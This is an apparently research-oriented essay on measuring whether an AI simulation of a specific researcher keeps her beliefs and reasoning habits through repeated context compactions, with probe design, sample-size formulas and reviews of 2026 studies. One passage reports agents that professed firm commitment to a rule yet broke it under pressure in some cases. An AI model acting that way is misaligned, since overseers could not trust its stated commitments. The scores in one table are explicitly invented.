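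One safeguard, which none of these studies tested, is a waiting list that the simulation doesn't see. A new view would move from the list to the registry when she expresses it again independently, or when she gives something up for it, as she gave up the better table. Entries about a single project should expire when the project ends. However, a compaction may remove the remark from the context before she repeats it. For doubtful cases, the scaffold could therefore add a pointer such as "turn 412 discusses separate cut-offs", without stating what she believes. The simulation would have to search for that turn, but it would find her own words, including the "might be nothing" about the dates.

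## Testing whether the person survived

To find out whether the simulated researcher still decides as the real one would, the laboratory has to ask both the same questions, because a well-kept registry doesn't show this. It also has to repeat the questions to the simulation as compactions accumulate.

### Turning the inventory into probes

The researcher should answer every probe before the run starts, because only she can supply the right answers. Her answers must stay out of the source record, where the simulation could find them. The probes should avoid the wording of the persona block. Otherwise, an agent that copies a phrase from the block will score as well as one that applies what the block says.

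Each inventory item can produce both survey questions and research judgements:

| Item | Survey question | Research judgement | Her answer to the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (belief) | How likely is a result from one benchmark to fail on a second? | Would you bet against this result at even odds? Would you stake four to win one? | Yes to the first, no to the second |
| 7 (priority) | How much performance would you give up for a method you can explain? | Choose between two methods when the explainable one is 5 per cent worse, then when it is 15 per cent worse | The explainable one, then the other |
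| 11 (habit) | What do you do first when a result is better than you expected? | The score has jumped by 20 points overnight. Write your next three steps | A check for measurement faults comes first |

The survey questions are quick to score, but they test little more than whether the agent can describe her. On *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for imitating individuals, GPT-5 picked a person's real reply from four options 71.2 per cent of the time. When GPT-5 had to write the reply itself, a judge model chose its version over three decoys only 48.5 per cent of the time.

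The best test cases for research judgement are decisions she has already made. *Work Agents* (2026) recommends testing a simulated professional on held-out cases that the real person decided or assessed from comparable information. The laboratory could take twenty choices from her notebooks, such as whether to drop a project last March, remove them from the source record, and give the simulation what she knew at the time. *Work Agents* also suggests comparing the simulation with an agent that knows only the person's preferences, to see whether the simulation also captures her judgement.

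She has no earlier answer to compare with views the simulation forms during the run, such as its rejection of separate cut-offs at turn 412, but she can read the results the simulation had at that point and decide for herself.

The laboratory can find probes on which she departs from the typical answer by giving the same list to five colleagues in her field and keeping the questions on which she disagrees with most of them. About a fifth of the final set should still be questions on which she agrees with them, to detect a simulation that has started disagreeing with them about everything. The laboratory should choose the probes before it sees any of the simulation's answers, because if it chose questions the simulation had already answered correctly, the score would tend to fall the next time by chance alone.

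### Five conditions

The laboratory gives the probes to disposable copies of the agent, as Ding and colleagues did. At each compaction, it needs copies in five conditions. The scores below are invented and show the share of probes on which the copy agrees with the real researcher.

| Condition | What the copy receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | The uncompacted history, including the interviews the agent read on Monday | 70% |
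| Compacted history | The summary in place of that history | 60% |
| Compacted history with memory | The same summary, plus the persona block, registry or other memory that the laboratory has chosen | 68% |
| No person | A summary of the same project, carried out by an agent that never received a person | 50% |
| Different person | A summary of the same project and a memory of the same design, both for a colleague of hers | 55% |

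The first two copies have no persona block, so they differ only in whether a compactor has summarized the history. The other comparisons each isolate something else:

| Comparison | What it isolates | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full history and no person | What knowing her adds before any compaction | 20 |
| Full history and compacted history | What compaction removes | 10 |
| Compacted history and no person | What the summary still says about her | 10 |
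| Compacted history with and without memory | What the memory restores | 8 |
| Her memory and a colleague's | How much depends on its being her | 13 |

The retained share is (60 − 50) / (70 − 50), or 0.5, with the summary alone, and (68 − 50) / (70 − 50), or 0.9, with the memory. The share can exceed 1 because a model may use a short block at the end of its context better than an interview that appears 100,000 tokens earlier.

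The different-person condition uses a colleague's record in place of hers and scores the result against her answers. This measures how much of the gain is not specific to her, because a detailed description of any careful researcher may make the model answer more as she would. Here, that effect accounts for 5 points of the 18-point difference between her simulation with memory and the copy with no person. If the colleague's record scored as well as her own, the probes would not be identifying her.

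The laboratory would miss a gradual loss if it compared each copy only with the previous one, because the copy before the fourth compaction has already been through three. The full-history copy should therefore contain everything since Monday. By Thursday that may be 850,000 tokens, which some models can't accept and others will handle badly. If the model can't use the full history, the laboratory can use the score from just before the first compaction as the reference for the inventory probes.

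Adding the memory to an existing summary shows what the memory contributes at that moment. If the memory had been there since Monday, the simulation would have made different choices and the compactor would have had different material to summarize, so the laboratory also needs some runs with the memory switched on throughout. A careful test would also include a no-person copy with a full history, because shortening a context can itself change a model's answers.

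### The person's own consistency

The real researcher won't answer every probe the same way twice, so a faithful simulation doesn't have to agree with her every time. She should answer the whole list again two or three weeks later, ideally before the run. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the 71.7 per cent accuracy of the Twin-2K-500 simulations is about 87.7 per cent of the human retest benchmark. That implies people matched about 82 per cent of their earlier answers. Park and colleagues' participants matched 79.5 per cent of theirs.

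If the researcher also matches 82 per cent, the laboratory can compute how much of the possible gain each copy achieves:

share of possible gain = (score − score with no person) / (retest agreement − score with no person)

This gives 20 / 32, or 0.63, with the full history, 0.56 with the summary and memory, and 0.31 with the summary alone. The retained share of 0.9 means the memory makes up for most of what compaction removed. But the simulation still captures little more than half of what it could, mostly because the rest was already missing before compaction.

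A simulation can match a person's answers more often than she matches her own on a retest. If she gives her usual answer to each yes-or-no question 90 per cent of the time, two of her attempts will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a simulation that always gave her usual answer would match 90 per cent of her answers. Questions on which she often changes her mind are poor probes, and the retest shows which to drop.

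### How many probes, and how many runs

Suppose the laboratory wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 70 to 60 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The standard constant for those two error rates is 7.85. If each condition gets its own set of probes, the number it needs per condition is:

n = 7.85 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² = 353

It needs far fewer if both copies get the same probes, because then only the answers that change matter. Say that 20 per cent of answers change, with 15 per cent going from agreement to disagreement and 5 per cent the other way:

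n = 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.1² = 157

A slightly more exact formula gives 155 probes, or about 13 for each of the twelve inventory items. If 30 per cent of answers changed with the same net fall, the laboratory would need about 235. A small pilot can show which figure is closer.

Both calculations assume that the probes are independent, but probes from one run all go to copies with the same summary. If that summary dropped the researcher's 10 per cent limit, every probe about the limit will tend to fail. Another hundred probes would confirm the failure without showing how often other summaries drop it. The usual correction is:

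probes needed = n × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of probes per run, and ρ measures how alike the changes within a run are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 31 probes per run and ρ at 0, five runs would be enough. With ρ at 0.1, the multiplier is 4, and the laboratory needs 620 probes from 20 runs. At that value of ρ, the laboratory needs at least 16 runs however many probes each contains, because a run never gives more information than ten independent probes.

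Summarizing one history 20 times takes less compute than running the project 20 times, but it captures only the variation from the compactor, not from the work itself. With 20 runs, 31 probes and five conditions, testing one compaction requires 3,100 answers, so it makes sense to test all five conditions only after the first and last compactions.

Asking one copy the same probe many times doesn't add independent evidence. *Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026) collected 50 answers to each of seven probes and averaged the answers to each probe before running a significance test, so the test counted seven observations instead of 350.

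### Scoring reasoning habits

A tester can automatically score a bet or a choice between two methods. But habits show in longer texts, such as a plan for the next experiment, and somebody has to judge whether the plan is like one the person would write.

**Blind attribution.** Colleagues who know the researcher read two unlabelled plans, one by her and one by the simulation, and say which is hers. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement with a chat game for three people who know each other. One chats for up to ten minutes with the other two, who both claim to be the same person, and has to pick the real one. The judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which could easily be chance. Those who were wrong reported an average confidence of 72 per cent.

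Wellyanto and colleagues then built a simulation of one of the paper's authors, using about 434,000 messages from his conversations, a personality test, a description of his writing style and a short autobiography. His friends and colleagues chose the simulation over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds and chose him over the simulation in 13 of 20, but neither result differs reliably from guessing.

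A simulation can therefore pass such a test because the judges can't spot any imitation. The laboratory should include plans that a colleague wrote while imitating the researcher. If the judges can't pick those out, their failure to pick out the simulation means little. The laboratory also needs about 85 independent judgements to distinguish judges who are right 65 per cent of the time from judges who are guessing.

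The judges also have to know her. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), seven acquaintances chose a real person's replies more often than those of any simulation, but five strangers did not. Even acquaintances may focus on the wrong things. Players in the chat game talked mostly about vocabulary, spelling, punctuation, and how diligent or sociable somebody seemed, and rarely about values or preferences, so a simulation with the researcher's voice but none of her habits could do well. The laboratory should have all the plans, including the real ones, rewritten in the same plain style before the colleagues read them.

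*Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses atomic scoring, in which GPT-4o rates each sentence of a text from 1 to 5 on a personality trait. The main measure is the share of scorable sentences within the assigned character's range. In one example, the character is neither extroverted nor introverted. One text is mild throughout, while another swings between delight in company and a wish to be alone. Both look neutral on average, but every sentence of the first fits the character and no sentence of the second does.

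GPT-4o had the most trouble playing moderate characters. When it played someone at the high end of a trait, 98 per cent of its sentences fitted the character in interviews and 95 per cent in social media posts. For someone in the middle, the figures were 40 and 19 per cent. The model is old and the characters were one-line personality types. But the researcher's 60 per cent on single benchmarks is also a moderate position, and a test that averages over a whole plan could miss the same kind of swing.

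A judge can apply this to her plans by labeling each statement as fitting an inventory item, contradicting it or being unrelated to it. Suppose a plan has 20 statements, eight of which concern an unexpectedly good result. Five treat the result as a possible measurement fault and three already build on it. The score for item 11 is 5/8, although a colleague who read the whole plan might well have passed it. These scores don't reflect order, and she looks for a fault before she looks for an explanation, so the judge has to check the sequence separately.

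**Multi-turn questioning.** One good answer may only repeat a phrase from the persona block, whereas a chain of questions forces the simulation to build on what it has just said. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, adapted this from interrogation methods. A model asks ten questions about a person's life, then 40 follow-ups that each depend on earlier answers, checks factual claims on the web, and finally repeats the first ten. The score for internal consistency combines two shares, the answers that contain something substantive (c) and those that contradict nothing said before (k):

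internal consistency = 2ck / (c + k)

The 63 people who took the test averaged 0.90, and the best of eight groups of simulated people averaged 0.81. The Twin-2K-500 simulations, the only group built from real individuals' survey answers, scored 0.53. They almost never contradicted themselves (k was 0.98), but gave a substantive answer only 38 per cent of the time. A simulation that has lost its details may become evasive in the same way, so the tester should count evasions as well as errors.

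PICON deliberately leaves out values, preferences, personality and style because real people hold views that seem to conflict. It therefore doesn't score reasoning habits, but its chained questions could test them. For item 12, the tester might describe a drop in accuracy that has two plausible explanations and ask what to do next. If the simulation proposes a case where the explanations predict different results, the tester says that case would cost too much and asks for another. The tester then asks which outcome would decide between the explanations. A simulation that kept only a phrase about comparing explanations will probably run out of cases. The real researcher should answer the same chain of questions so that the tester can compare the two sets of answers.

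The studies report fairly good agreement between model judges and people, but they use different statistical scales, so figures from different rows can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | What the judges decided | Model and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Which of two sentences shows more of a trait | 0.67 to 0.76 (Kendall's τ) | 0.74 to 0.96 (Fleiss' κ) |
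| Kim and colleagues | Evasion and contradiction | 0.83 (Gwet's AC1) | 0.89 (Gwet's AC1) |
| Fraile Navarro | Whether the agent recognized the channel | 0.93 (κ) | – |
| Fraile Navarro | Whether the agent treated its persona as somebody else | 0.80 (κ) | – |

None of these judges had to decide whether a plan reflects one person's way of reasoning, which is harder. High agreement on one question also doesn't guarantee high agreement on another. Fraile Navarro's coders disagreed about replies that named both the persona and the model, and Ding and colleagues' five judges disagreed about the size of the shift. Before a model scores thousands of statements, two of the researcher's colleagues should label fifty of them independently. If they can't agree on what counts as an instance of item 12, the laboratory needs to rewrite the item.

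### Identity measures proposed in 2026

Several papers from 2026 propose general measures of whether an agent has kept its identity. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) lists five properties: identifiability (a stable signature that distinguishes the agent from others), continuity (smooth change), consistency (stable answers to repeated questions), persistence over time, and recovery after a disturbance.

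Its most useful distinction for a simulated person is between weak persistence, where every ingredient of the identity appears at some point in a period, and strong persistence, where all of them are present together. If the simulation passes probes on each of the twelve items 90 per cent of the time, and the items fail independently, all twelve are present together only 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²). Some of the laboratory's probes should therefore require two items at once, such as a choice between two experiments that depends on both her limit on lost performance and her preference for small tests.

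An agent that is consistently wrong about the researcher can still score high on four of the five properties. Identifiability is the exception, but only when the agent is compared with the researcher's own answers rather than with an earlier state of the agent. The laboratory can measure identifiability by scoring the simulation of the researcher against both her own answers and a colleague's.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, come closer to meeting the five conditions. They tested whether an agent stays the same when its operator replaces the underlying model but keeps its persona and memory. They ran each of three models with the persona, with the persona again in a fresh session, without the persona, and with an added reminder of who the agent was. Any laboratory should copy the repeated session, because it gives a noise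 floor, the amount results vary when nothing has changed. The repeats differed by at most 0.8 percentage points, while two of the three possible model swaps changed the agent's compliance with rules by 2.5 and 3.3 points.

Before pressuring each agent to break a rule, they also asked how it would handle such pressure. Every agent expressed a strong commitment in every run, but with the persona in place, the three models still broke the rule in 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of cases. Asking only about commitments would have shown no difference between the models.

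The persona, an invented compliance assistant, had a measurable effect on only one of the three models, raising its compliance by 5.8 points. The effect on the other two was too close to zero to measure. The same could happen when simulating a real person if the probes ask for behaviour that the model would show anyway.

Tanner's measure is the most mathematical and the least ready for use. It compares the distributions of an agent's answers, giving a distance of 0 if they are identical and about 0.83 if they don't overlap. Distances between answers to different questions were at the maximum whether or not the agent had its identity document, so they couldn't be used to detect the document's effect. Distances between answers to the same question with and without the document were more informative, ranging from 0.28 to 0.83 across seven questions. A laboratory could use such a distance to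 discard probes that a model answers the same way with or without the researcher's record.

But Tanner compared only the first ten tokens of each answer, which can show a change of manner and miss a change of belief. The study covered one agent, and Tanner also rated the quality of its answers. An apparent drift in long contexts came from padding them with repeated text. Varied padding produced no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens. The no-person copies in a compaction test should therefore contain a realistic project history, since repetitive filler can itself change the answers.

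### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared a simulation of a real person with that person at each stage of repeated compaction. This is hard to confirm, because relevant work could appear under names such as agent memory, digital twins or role-play, and new papers come out every week.

Each of the closest studies leaves out one part of this test. Tirmazi and colleagues model a single compaction and describe repeated compaction as a natural extension. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains agents to work with compacted histories and includes a detailed rubric for judging summaries, which covers requirements, the current state, past failures and next steps. The rubric item closest to a person's thinking checks that the summary preserves rejected hypotheses. Kang and colleagues keep the agent's memory fixed and change the model. The studies of real people compare simulations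 with their originals but don't put the simulations to work for days.

Existing methods are enough to run the missing experiment. Researchers who already have people's interviews and retest answers could give each simulation a long task, compact its history six times, and ask the held-out questions again after each compaction. Survey questions alone would reveal little about reasoning habits, but they would provide the first measurement of the retained share for real people over more than one compaction. A laboratory could also test those habits by giving a willing researcher the same results and experimental decisions as her simulation, without showing her its choices.
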